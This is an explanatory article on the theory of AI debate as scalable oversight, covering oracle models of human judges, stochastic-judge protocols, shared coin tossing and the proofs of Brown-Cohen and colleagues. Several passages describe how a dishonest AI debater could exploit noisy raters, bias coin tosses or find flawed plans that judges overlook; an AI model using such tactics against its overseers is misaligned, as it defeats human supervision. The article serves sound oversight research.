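# The human judge as a noisy oracle in the theory of AI debate

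## What does it mean to model a human judge as an oracle?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge with little time decides which is right. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise capable AI systems with limited human attention.

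Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced debate as a training game. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and the systems learn it by self-play, as Go programs do. The method depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

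A debate can be short even when the full reasoning behind an answer is enormous. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters do not list beaches, temperatures or fares. The complete case is a tree of every point and counterpoint, and the debate follows only the branch that both sides think will decide the question.

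The theory of debate studies how large this saving can be. Suppose an argument has a million steps, each of which a person could check. Can a debate determine whether the conclusion follows if the person checks only a handful of them? Can it still do so if the person would not always give the same answer to the same question? Answering these questions requires a mathematical model of the person.

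### Oracles, machines and transcripts

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle O, a black box that takes a question z, written as a string of l bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no in a single step. The theory must not depend on how the box arrives at its answer. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also represent other outside information, such as a search result or a camera reading.

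An oracle machine M is a step-by-step procedure that may put questions to the oracle along the way. Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies:

1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Discard any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
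3. Pool the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Look for the sources of those differences with a meta-regression.

The plan is M, and the existing literature is its input x. Much of the work is mechanical, but deciding whether a study contains a *clear* flaw takes judgement, so M has to consult O for that. The plan's output, M(x), is 1 if the verdict is that caffeine helps and 0 otherwise.

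If M takes T steps, its transcript is a string of T entries, one per step, ending with the verdict. Each entry depends on a limited set of earlier ones. A mechanical step depends on a few bits, while an oracle query depends on the whole text of the question, which can be up to l bits long. For instance, the entry "this study has a clear flaw" depends only on the description of the study that M gives the judge. This locality makes it possible to check one step without reading the rest of the transcript.

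Following the plan with real people requires one human judgement per query, which could mean as many as T judgements. A language model could predict all the answers instead, but then nobody would have a reason to trust them. Debate should make the predictions trustworthy without requiring all those judgements. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, says that debate should create the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

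Debater A claims that M(x) = 1, debater B disputes it, and an efficient procedure, the verifier V, decides between them. All three may query O. When a debater does so, the model predicts what a person would answer from what it has learned about people. Only the verifier's queries go to an actual human rater, so only they count toward the human effort required.

Two numbers describe how well a debate protocol works. Completeness, c, is the lowest probability that A wins when the claim is true and A plays honestly. Soundness, s, is the highest probability that A wins when the claim is false and B plays honestly. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, and a constant gap between them is enough, since one can repeat the debate and take the majority result. Both numbers are worst cases over every possible opponent, including opponents with unlimited computing time. The honest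 debater, however, must work in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The verifier must do far less work than that, and ideally asks the judge a constant number of questions however long M runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate that meets both requirements doubly-efficient.

### Why the judge is a black box, and why that calls for two debaters

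The 2018 paper modelled the human more simply, as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. Irving and colleagues showed that with such a judge and debaters of unlimited power, optimal play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. But their theorem lets the theorist choose the judging algorithm to suit the problem. We can't choose the algorithm behind human judgement, and nobody knows what it is, so we can only ask people questions and record their replies. The oracle model takes the judge as given, and the designer chooses only M.

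This restriction rules out some of the best-known tools for checking an untrusted computation, including interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier by exchanging messages. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, established that a single prover is enough for everything in PSPACE, so a second debater might seem unnecessary.

The proof is hard to apply to a human judge because it translates logic into arithmetic, so "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The translated formula has a value for any a and b in a suitable finite number system, including numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a verifier who tests a false claim at one random point will very probably expose it. To run the test, though, the verifier has to evaluate the whole formula at that point. If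 the formula contains a call to a human judge, somebody must ask the judge a question whose bits are, say, 17 and 5 instead of 0 and 1. A rater can decide whether a given study is flawed, but no study corresponds to that input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to results from the 1990s showing that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem both become false once computations may query a black box, so no cleverer proof could extend them to such computations. The PCP theorem says that a verifier can check a suitably encoded proof by reading three random bits of it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition behind a more recent impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

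Suppose, in a variant of the caffeine plan, that M asked the judge about 1,000 studies and reported whether the number of flawed ones was odd. A lone prover could reverse the verdict by falsifying one answer, and a verifier who checked ten answers at random would catch the lie only one time in a hundred. An opponent, B, who also knows how the judge would answer can point to the false entry. B's search for the error in effect replaces the algebraic test, and B needs no access to the judge's inner workings. The 2018 result still holds when an oracle is added for the same reason. The debaters take turns filling in the choices that the problem leaves open, and the judge then rules once, on an ordinary question.

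However, Chen and colleagues show that one prover suffices when the output tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers, or when the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. They consider this useful because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. For computations in general, the impossibility result still holds, and competition between provers is the known way around it.

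### The baseline: a judge who always gives the same answer

With a deterministic oracle, one that returns the same answer to a question every time, the protocol is short:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M on x, including a predicted answer for each query to the judge.
2. B names one step at which A has supposedly gone wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. V reads those entries and checks the step, asking the judge at most one question. If the step is correct, A wins. If it is not, B wins.

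In the caffeine case, A might strike out a study, claiming it has a clear flaw, and B might challenge that entry. V then shows the study to a human rater, and nobody looks at the other studies or the statistics.

To prove this, first suppose the claim is true. A can then run M once and write down the true transcript, which has no errors for B to point to. If the claim is false, A still needs a transcript that ends in 1. If each entry were correct given the entries before it, the transcript would be the true one and would end in 0. So at least one step does not follow from what it depends on, and B can find it by running M as well. B has to find the source of the error. If A has wrongly dropped a study, the pooled effect will also be wrong, but A may have computed it correctly from the remaining studies, in which case B loses by attacking the pooled effect.

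Honest debaters therefore always win, so c = 1 and s = 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in their Theorem 5.3 that, up to constant factors, each honest debater needs T log T time, while the verifier needs l log T time and a constant number of oracle queries. The log T factors arise because naming one position among T takes about log T bits.

This is called a debate with cross-examination. The parties may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep up a lie, and the verifier may read only selected parts of the transcript. Separate copies of a language model are easy to arrange by running the model several times or deleting the earlier messages from its context. The short protocol above relies mostly on selective reading. Without cross-examination, A has to state the complete memory contents of M at the halfway point, B chooses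 the half that contains the error, and they repeat this until a single step remains. That also works with a constant number of oracle queries, but the verifier has to read about log T complete memory states.

More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, drop the oracle, give the debaters unlimited computing power and count the bits that the verifier reads. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a logical circuit, and the other names a faulty gate. The verifier reads the gate's address, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. This takes log s + 3 bits for a circuit of size s, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This is close to the minimum, because the decision of a verifier that reads k bits can depend on at most 2^k positions, so any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires reading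 at least log n bits.

The baseline makes two demanding assumptions: that M consists of steps a person could judge, and that an honest debater can predict the judge's answer to any question M might raise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the second assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

### A judge whose answers vary

People are not deterministic oracles, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw is clear, and the same reviewer can change her mind a few days later. In their slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list "Human Judgement is Noisy" first among the challenges for the earlier model.

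Either debater can exploit this kind of variation, which breaks the baseline protocol. Suppose three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If an honest A writes "flawed" and B challenges it, the rater who answers will side with B one time in four. A dishonest B could win nearly half its debates against an honest A by challenging the most contested entry in the transcript.

A dishonest A can also exploit the variation among raters. Suppose there are twenty such studies and A enters the minority answer for every one. Each entry is plausible by itself, since a quarter of raters would have given it, but the chance that twenty independent raters would all answer that way is about one in a trillion. In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted this problem in simulations that involve chance, where a debater could choose the noise so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely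 improbable. They left open how to design a protocol for such cases.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the human judge as a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question z with a fixed probability, P[O(z) = 1]. Each answer is an independent draw, even when the same question is repeated. The judge is therefore equivalent to a table with one probability for each possible question. A verifier can estimate any entry in the table to any desired precision by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers.

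No individual fits this definition literally, because a person who has just called a study flawed will remember doing so, and a second reply from her adds little. The definition fits better if each query goes to a new rater drawn at random from a large pool, as in the caffeine example, where the verifier looks at the fraction of raters who see a flaw. Assuming a fixed probability also leaves out fatigue and any influence from earlier parts of the debate that are not in the question. A reworded question counts as a different question, with its own entry in the table.

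If the judge's answers are random, M's verdict can be random too, so "M(x) = 1" is no longer simply true or false. The definition instead counts the claim as true if M, run with this judge, outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and as false if that probability is below 1/3. There is no guarantee for probabilities in between. For example, if opinion on the caffeine studies is so divided that the plan would produce a verdict in favour of caffeine half the time, neither debater is right under the definition.

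The right answer is therefore whatever M would conclude from this particular judge's answers. Disagreement among raters is part of the problem that the debaters have to solve. Calling it a mistake about caffeine, or about anything else in the world, requires a second table, that of an ideal oracle O*, to compare with the stochastic oracle's. If nine in ten raters would call a sound study flawed because its statistics look unfamiliar, the correct probability for that entry is 0.9, and an honest debater has to report 0.9 even when it knows that the study is sound.

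## How does a debate proceed when the judge's answers are random?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the baseline protocol to a variable judge by having A state the probability that the judge will answer yes, rather than predict the answer itself. For a disputed caffeine study, A might state that three quarters of raters would call it clearly flawed. If B challenges this, the verifier asks many raters and compares their answers with A's figure, so an honest A no longer loses just because one rater disagreed.

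However, M cannot continue with only a probability, because it must either drop the study or keep it before it can pool the results. In a real run the judge would decide this, but in the debate nobody has asked the judge. The debaters therefore toss a coin weighted by A's probability and continue with the outcome.

### The protocol step by step

All three parties know the input x, the procedure M and the number K, which measures how sensitive M's verdict is to small changes in the judge's answer probabilities. A claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes it. The debate goes through the T steps of M in order, and each step has the same five parts:

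1. A states the probability that the next entry of the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. Honest debaters pick their numbers uniformly at random, which makes every value equally likely.
3. The debaters add the two numbers modulo 1, which means that they drop the whole-number part of the sum. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
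4. If the result is no larger than the probability A stated, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. B either accepts the step or aborts the debate. An honest B makes its own estimate of the probability and aborts if A's figure is too far from it.

If B never aborts, the verifier takes the last entry of the transcript as the verdict. If B aborts, the verifier tests A's probability at that one step, and the result decides the debate.

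For the mechanical steps of M, the honest probability is 0 or 1, so the coin has no effect. The verifier can settle a challenge to such a step by carrying it out.

When the judge's answers are random, A has to write the transcript one entry at a time, because later entries depend on coins that the debaters have not yet tossed. The debate therefore takes T rounds, whereas in the baseline protocol A could write the whole transcript at once. The verifier still looks only at the last entry or at one contested step.

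When both debaters follow the rules, the transcript is a single random run of M, and each possible transcript has nearly the same probability as it would if human raters answered every question. An honest debater can therefore lose even when nobody cheats. If M would output 1 in 70% of runs, A's claim counts as true, but about 30% of debates will still end in 0.

### Why the debaters share the coin

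If A tossed the coins alone, it could state the correct probability of 3/4 for every contested study and still report "no flaw" each time, just as a dishonest A could enter the minority answer throughout in the baseline protocol. B would have nothing to challenge, because every stated probability is correct and the verifier tests only one step. Correct probabilities are therefore not enough if A can choose the outcomes. If B tossed the coins instead, B would have the same advantage.

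Cryptographers met this problem long before AI debate. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) described a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car by tossing a coin over the telephone. Bob does not want to call heads and then have Alice tell him he lost. Blum recommended that two adversaries produce the coin jointly whenever a protocol requires one of them to choose bits at random but that one would gain by choosing them some other way, as A would here.

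Adding two numbers modulo 1 produces a fair result as long as one of the debaters is honest. Let u be the honest debater's number, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and let v be the opponent's. Picture the numbers from 0 to 1 laid out around a circle. Adding v modulo 1 rotates u around the circle by a distance v. A rotation does not bunch points together, so the result is spread as evenly as u was, whatever v is. In symbols, for every fixed v and every p between 0 and 1,

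P[(u + v) mod 1 ≤ p] = p.

For instance, suppose that A has stated p = 0.75 and the opponent's number is v = 0.4. The entry is 1 if u lies between 0.6 and 1, or between 0 and 0.35. The total length of those two ranges is 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75, which equals p. If the opponent picked a different v, the ranges would move but their total length would stay the same.

The argument fails if the opponent learns u before choosing v. An opponent who wants "no flaw" and sees u = 0.3 can answer 0.6, which gives 0.9 and makes the entry 0. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* illustrates this mistake with a story. Alice and Bob agree to each pick a random bit and combine the two to decide who has to pick up a piece of litter. Alice asks Bob for his bit first and then announces whichever bit makes him lose.

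Blum prevented this by having Alice commit to a secret number. She sends Bob a scrambled version of it, and reveals the number only after he has made his guess. She can cheat only if she can factor a 160-digit number, which Blum assumed to be infeasible. The theory of debate allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power, so it cannot use that assumption. The litter story comes with a warning that two parties with unlimited computing power cannot toss a fair coin just by talking to each other.

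Cross-examination solves the problem because the copy of A and the copy of B each supply a number without seeing the other's. A dishonest debater may plan its numbers in advance by any method, but it cannot fit them to an honest number that it has not seen.

A trusted outside source of randomness would work too. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) posted code for a version of the protocol in which the coin is a fixed part of the rules and neither debater contributes to it.

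A also has to state the probability before learning the sum. If A already knew that the sum was 0.74, it could state 0.73 instead of 0.75 and turn "flawed" into "no flaw". Raters would have to answer the question thousands of times before anyone could detect such a small change.

In the published protocol, B moves last and sees the new entry before deciding whether to abort. In the version that Irving posted, B has to accept or reject A's probability before the toss. Letting a party decide after the toss is a weakness in ordinary two-party coin tossing, because a party who dislikes the result can quit. In a debate, aborting sends A's probability to the verifier rather than giving B another toss. If the probability was accurate, B then loses with a probability of more than 98%.

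### What happens when B challenges a step?

Suppose A states 3/4 for a study and B aborts. The verifier asks many raters whether the study contains a clear methodological flaw, then compares the share who answer yes with 3/4. In this example, which comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A wins the debate if the share is "sufficiently close" to A's figure.

For example, with 400 raters and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, A wins if strictly between 70% and 80% of them answer yes, which is 281 to 319 raters.

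| Yes answers out of 400 | Share | Distance from 75% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 50 points | B |
| 280 | 70% | 5 points | B |
| 290 | 72.5% | 2.5 points | A |
| 318 | 79.5% | 4.5 points | A |
| 360 | 90% | 15 points | B |

The last row goes against A, even though A thought the study was probably flawed and nine raters in ten agree, because A's claim was about the size of the majority. With a stated probability of 3/4, the coin would keep the study in one debate out of four, while the raters would keep it only one time in ten. If the study favours caffeine, A gains from that difference.

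Sampling error can still count against an honest A. If exactly three quarters of all raters would see a flaw, the share among 400 of them has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points and falls outside the tolerance about 2% of the time. In the baseline protocol, B could win one time in four by challenging the same entry. The real protocol uses a much narrower tolerance (1/600 when K = 1), so it needs many more answers.

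B cannot challenge a toss because it was unlucky. If A stated 3/4, the sum came to 0.81 and the study stayed in, the entry stands and both debaters must continue from it. The raters are asked only how often they would give each answer, not whether "no flaw" was the right one.

The verifier needs human answers only if B challenges a step that depends on human judgement. If B accepts every step, the debate uses no human judgement, but A still has a reason to state accurate probabilities because B could challenge any of them.

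### What does the theorem guarantee?

Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues states how well this protocol works. Let L be the set of inputs for which the correct answer is yes. Suppose that M decides L in T steps using the stochastic oracle, asks questions of at most l bits, and is K-Lipschitz, the formal name for the limit K on its sensitivity. Then the protocol has the following properties, where O(·) means "at most a constant times":

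- **Completeness 3/5.** If x is in L, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against every possible B.
- **Soundness 2/5.** If x is not in L, A wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B, whatever A does.
- **Debater time O(K²T log T).** This is the work an honest debater has to do.
- **Verifier time O(K² + l log T).**
- **Verifier queries O(K²).** This is the number of human answers needed after a challenge.

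The debater's time and the number of queries are both larger than in the baseline by a factor of K². The debater spends the extra time estimating a probability at each of the T steps, which takes on the order of K² log T simulated answers per step. The verifier estimates a probability only once, using answers from real people.

The number of human answers depends on T only through K. If K stays the same as the procedure gets longer, a plan with a million steps needs no more human answers than one with a thousand. But if K grows as fast as the square root of T, the K² queries are no longer fewer than the T questions M could have asked the judge directly.

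Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to this code, the checked proof covers the correctness of the protocol but counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory. The constants in the checked proof also differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the checked ones if unsure.

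### How many debates make the answer reliable?

A 60% chance of winning sounds weak. When Irving announced the Lean proof, Kevin Buzzard asked whether the 3/5 figures were "marks out of 5". Irving replied that they are probabilities of success and that it matters only that they exceed 1/2. (The announcement gave 3/5 for soundness as well, because it counted B's chance of winning when the claim is false.)

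A single debate per question can be enough for training, because the debaters learn to maximise their chance of winning, and the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent. Training therefore rewards honesty on average, even though the wrong side often wins individual debates.

Somebody who wants to rely on the answer to a particular question can repeat the debate with fresh coins and fresh raters, and take the majority verdict. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, gives the number of repetitions. If each of n debates reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, then

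P[the majority is wrong] ≤ exp(−2n(3/5 − 1/2)²) = exp(−n/50).

To bring this down to 1%, n has to be at least 50 ln 100, or about 230, so 231 debates are enough if we use an odd number to avoid ties. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes 347. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every distribution of this kind. By a normal approximation, about 130 debates would be enough for 1%. The bound also holds against an opponent who changes tactics from one debate to the next, since the honest debater's 60% chance does not depend on what the opponent does.

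If every debate ends in a challenge, 231 debates need 231 times as many human answers as one. This factor is the same for short and long procedures, so the total number of human answers still does not grow with T.

After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human raters. A user would trust A's output unless B aborts. The 3/5 and 2/5 in the theorem depend on a verifier who can question real people, so they carry over to this use only if training has taught B to challenge the errors that raters would have confirmed.

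### What if A also has to propose the plan?

So far, the researcher has written the plan for the meta-analysis. More often, a person would only ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students and leave the method to the AI system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case by letting A begin the debate with a witness, w, a proposed solution that somebody can check. Here, the witness is a plan with a step-by-step justification.

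M now goes through the plan and its justification, checking that each step is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. A and B debate this longer procedure under the same rules as before, with both x and w as input. B can challenge A's probability that raters would accept a step of the justification, just as B can challenge a probability about a flawed study.

Theorem 7.2 gives this version the same completeness, soundness and resource bounds as Theorem 6.2, but the debate is now about whether a good witness exists. The claim counts as true if *some* witness makes M output 1 with probability above 2/3, and as false if *every* witness gives a probability below 1/3. A therefore needs one good witness, and B only has to refute the one A offers.

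A long justification can fail the first condition even if almost all raters would accept each step. Suppose a justification has 100 steps, and 99% of raters would accept each one. If M queries one rater about each step and requires every answer to be yes, the justification passes only about 37% of the time, so it does not qualify as a witness. The designer can avoid this by having M query several raters about each step and use the majority answer.

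The theorem also assumes that an honest A already has the witness. The time limit covers arguing for the plan but not finding it, which may be much harder. For many problems, such as finding a proof, checking a solution is far easier than discovering one.

The condition for a false claim demands a lot of the raters, because a dishonest A can search an enormous number of plans for one whose faults they would overlook. If such a plan passes the check with probability above 2/3, the claim counts as true under the definition, even if caffeine does nothing for learning. B may know what is wrong with the plan and still have nothing to challenge, because A has correctly predicted that the raters will approve it.

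## Why does the error not grow with the number of steps?

The obvious way to use a fallible judge on a long argument is to have the judge check every step. If each check goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of T checks goes wrong is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If the judge errs independently on each check with probability ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over ten steps, 63% over a hundred and 99.996% over a thousand. Keeping that chance below 1% over a thousand steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 checks. If the mistakes are false alarms, a rule that rejects any transcript in which the judge finds an error would, at ε = 0.01, reject almost every honest transcript of a thousand steps.

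The debate protocol keeps the error from growing with the number of steps because the verifier checks at most one step, the one that B challenges. But A still has to state a probability at every step, which it estimates from a finite number of simulated answers. Nearly all of these estimates will be slightly wrong, and most will go unchecked.

### How small errors can change the verdict

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that changes of order 1/T in the judge's answer probabilities can add up over T steps to a constant change in the probability of M's verdict.

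For example, suppose M asks 1,000 different questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. If all raters would answer yes to every question, M always outputs 1, and A's claim is true under the definition. If one rater in 1,000 would answer no to each question, M outputs 1 with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If two in 1,000 would answer no, the probability falls to 14%, and the claim is false. But in all three cases, a hundred raters answering any one of these questions would probably all say yes.

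Any estimate of how people would answer contains small errors. A few errors barely change a population's average answer to a yes-or-no question, but a single error reverses the result if the goal is to find out whether the number of yes answers is odd. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a procedure this fragile is hardly worth running accurately, even with a real person answering every query.

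### The smoothness condition

The theorem therefore needs a limit on how strongly M's verdict can react to the judge. Definition 6.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues provides one. Write M^O for the procedure M run with the judge O. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

"Sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the values if there is no largest one. The left-hand side is the largest change in the probability of the verdict over all inputs x. The right-hand side contains the largest difference between the two judges' tables on any single question. If K = 2 and no entry differs by more than one percentage point, the probability of the verdict changes by less than two points.

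Whether the condition holds depends on both M and the judge, so the same plan may be smooth for one pool of raters but not for another. O′ can be any table, including one in which every entry has moved in the most damaging direction.

Every procedure with T steps satisfies the definition for some K of order T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this as an observation, and we can prove it by replacing one judge's answers with another's, one step at a time. The two judges, O and O′, have probabilities that differ by at most δ on any question. In the first run of M, O answers everything. In the second, O′ answers at step 1 and O at all later steps. In the third, O′ answers at steps 1 and 2, and so on until O′ answers everything.

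Each run differs from the one before it at a single step. Call that step t. Before step t, the two runs use the same judges, so they reach any given question with the same probability. Suppose O would answer yes to this question with probability p, and O′ with probability p′. Let v₁ be the probability that M goes on to output 1 after a yes, and v₀ the probability that it does so after a no. O answers all the later questions in both runs, so v₁ and v₀ are the same for both. Replacing the answer at step t therefore changes the probability of the verdict by

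|p′ − p| · |v₁ − v₀| ≤ δ.

After at most T replacements, the total change is at most Tδ, so any K greater than T satisfies the definition.

The procedure that requires 1,000 yes answers comes close to this limit. When every probability fell by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the verdict shifted by 63 points, compared with a bound of 100. K can be much smaller when a single answer rarely decides the outcome, because |v₁ − v₀| is then small at most steps.

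### Why an honest A wins with a true claim

The proof of Theorem 6.2 sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and expresses every tolerance as a fraction of 1/d. If A's stated probabilities all lie within 1/d of the real ones, the debate behaves like M run with a slightly altered judge. The smoothness condition then limits the change in the verdict's probability to less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

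An honest A stays well within this limit. At each step it simulates R = 192d² log(100T) answers, using the natural logarithm, and states the share that are yes. To find out how often this share misses, the proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of independent yes-or-no answers can stray from its expected value. For N answers with true probability p,

P[|share − p| ≥ s] < 2 exp(−s²N/3).

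With s = 1/(8d) and N = R, the failure probability at each step is below 1/(50T). The chance that A is off by 1/(8d) or more at any of the T steps is therefore at most 1/50.

B can try to win by challenging one of A's accurate figures. The verifier then collects r = 192d² log 100 answers from human raters. By the same bound, the raters' share lies within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. A's figure is also within 1/(8d) of the true probability, so in those cases it differs from the raters' share by less than 1/(4d), the verifier's tolerance, and A wins.

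If B never challenges, the shared coin makes each entry 1 with exactly the probability that A stated, so the transcript is a run of M with a judge O′ whose table contains A's figures. Since M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when O answers, it does so with probability above 2/3 − 1/150 when O′ answers.

B could also combine these tactics by letting the debate run and challenging only if the coins start to favour A. The proof covers all such strategies by comparing the debate with a procedure M′, which runs M but changes a final 1 into a 0 with probability 1/50. A's chance of success under M′ is therefore at most 49/50 at any point in the run. Since A wins a challenge with probability at least 49/50, B cannot reduce A's chance of winning below its chance under M′ by challenging.

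The proof then works backwards from the last step to the first. Suppose that the debate has reached step t, that A's figures have been accurate so far and that B has not challenged. The induction establishes that some judge O_t, within 1/d of the real one, satisfies

P[A wins from here] ≥ P[M′ outputs 1 from here with judge O_t] · (1 − 1/(50T))^(T−t).

At step T this holds because the verifier just reads off the last entry. Each step backwards adds one more factor of 1 − 1/(50T), to allow for the chance that A's estimate at that step fails. At the start of the debate there are T such factors, and their product is at least 49/50. Altogether,

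P[A wins] ≥ (2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which exceeds the 3/5 in the theorem. One factor of 49/50 comes from the handicap in M′, and the other from A's sampling failures.

### Why an honest B defeats a false claim

When the claim is false, A may state any probabilities, and B has to catch the errors that matter. At each step, B simulates R answers and aborts unless its share is within 1/(2d) of A's figure. The proof considers three cases, depending on how far A's figure is from the true probability. The percentage points in the table are for K = 1, which makes d = 150.

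| Error in A's figure | Size when K = 1 | B's response | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3/(8d) | Under 0.25 points | Accepts, except with probability below 1/(50T) | About the same as if M ran with a slightly altered judge |
| From 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | May accept or challenge | If B accepts, as in the row above; if B challenges, below 1/50 |
| 3/(4d) or more | 0.5 points or more | Challenges, except with probability below 1/(50T) | Below 1/25 |

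If A's figure is close to the truth, B challenges it only when B's own estimate is off by more than 1/(8d). The verifier may rule either way on such a challenge, so the proof counts each one as a win for A. The probability of such a challenge is below 1/(50T) at each step, so over all T steps these challenges add at most 1/50 to A's chance of winning.

In the middle range, B's estimate may fall on either side of the threshold, so nobody can predict whether B will challenge. The proof covers both cases. If B accepts, A's figure is still within 1/d of the truth, and the smoothness condition limits the effect of that error. If B challenges, A survives only if the raters' share misses the true probability by more than 1/(8d), which happens less than 2% of the time. This range allows B to be honest without being able to measure A's error exactly.

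If A's figure is far from the true value, B accepts it only when B's own estimate is off by more than 1/(4d), which has probability below 1/(50T). If B challenges the figure, A wins only if the raters' answers are unusually misleading, which has probability below 1/50. A's total chance of winning with such a figure is therefore below 1/25.

The proof again uses a modified procedure M′, but this time it favours A by changing a final 0 into a 1 with probability 1/25. A's chance under this M′ is always at least 1/25. A large lie gives A a smaller chance than that, so it cannot raise A's chance above what M′ already allows. Adding everything up,

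P[A wins] ≤ 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is by far the largest, and it comes from M's own randomness rather than from the debate. The 1/150 is for small errors that B lets through, the 1/25 is for the change made in M′, and the 1/50 is for B's challenges to figures that were close to the truth. These terms add up to exactly the error allowed, whereas the calculation for a true claim has a margin of about 3 percentage points.

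### Where the number of steps drops out

Neither total contains T, for three reasons.

First, the verifier tests only one of A's figures, so its 2% risk of misjudging an honest A counts only once. If it tested every figure in a debate of 1,000 steps, with an independent 2% risk each time, and A had to pass every test, an honest A would succeed with probability 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion.

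Second, the debaters take more samples per step in longer debates. They estimate a probability at each of the T steps, so if they took a fixed number of samples per step, the chance of at least one failure would also grow with T. But the probability of a failure at any one step falls exponentially with the number of samples, so making it T times smaller takes only an additional number of samples proportional to log T. The number of samples per step is proportional to log(100T), which is about 11.5 when T = 1,000 and about 18.4 when T = 1,000,000. A debate a thousand times as long needs only 60% more samples per step. The samples are simulated answers, so taking more of them doesn't require more human raters.

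Third, smoothness limits the effect of the small errors that remain even when every estimate succeeds. Even then, A may be off by a tenth of a percentage point at every step, and B will usually have no reason to challenge. Only the limit on M's sensitivity keeps these errors from adding up to a different verdict.

If K grows with T, the first two reasons still hold but the third fails. For example, suppose the designer wrongly uses the tolerances for K = 1 in the procedure that requires 1,000 yes answers. Suppose also that the true probability of a yes is 0.998 for every question, so M outputs 1 only 14% of the time and A's claim is false. A states 0.9995 every time. Each stated probability is too high by 0.15 percentage points, which falls in the first row of the table, so B will probably accept all of them. The transcript then ends in 1 about 61% of the time, so A wins more than half of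 these debates with a false claim.

The theorem rules this out by making d grow in proportion to K. The verdict then shifts by at most 1/150 even for a fragile procedure, the 3/5 and 2/5 bounds still hold, and the error does not grow with the length of the debate. However, the tolerances become narrower, and the number of samples grows with d². If K is of order T, the verifier needs on the order of T² human answers to test a single step, although M would have asked at most T questions.

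### What if M asks the same question twice?

The induction treats the debate as a run of M with an altered judge, so it has to specify the altered judge's table. Working backwards, it takes the table for the later steps and sets the probability for the question at step t to A's figure. If M asks the same question again at a later step, this change overwrites A's figure from that later step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this case in their proof, and they do not assume that M never repeats a question.

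The case where A states different probabilities for the same question needs its own argument. Suppose M asks the same question twice and outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. If A states 0.51 the first time and 0.49 the second, M outputs 1 with probability 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601. With a judge who answers yes with the same probability p both times, that probability is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. So no single table can reproduce this debate, but the smoothness condition compares M only under judges who each have a single table.

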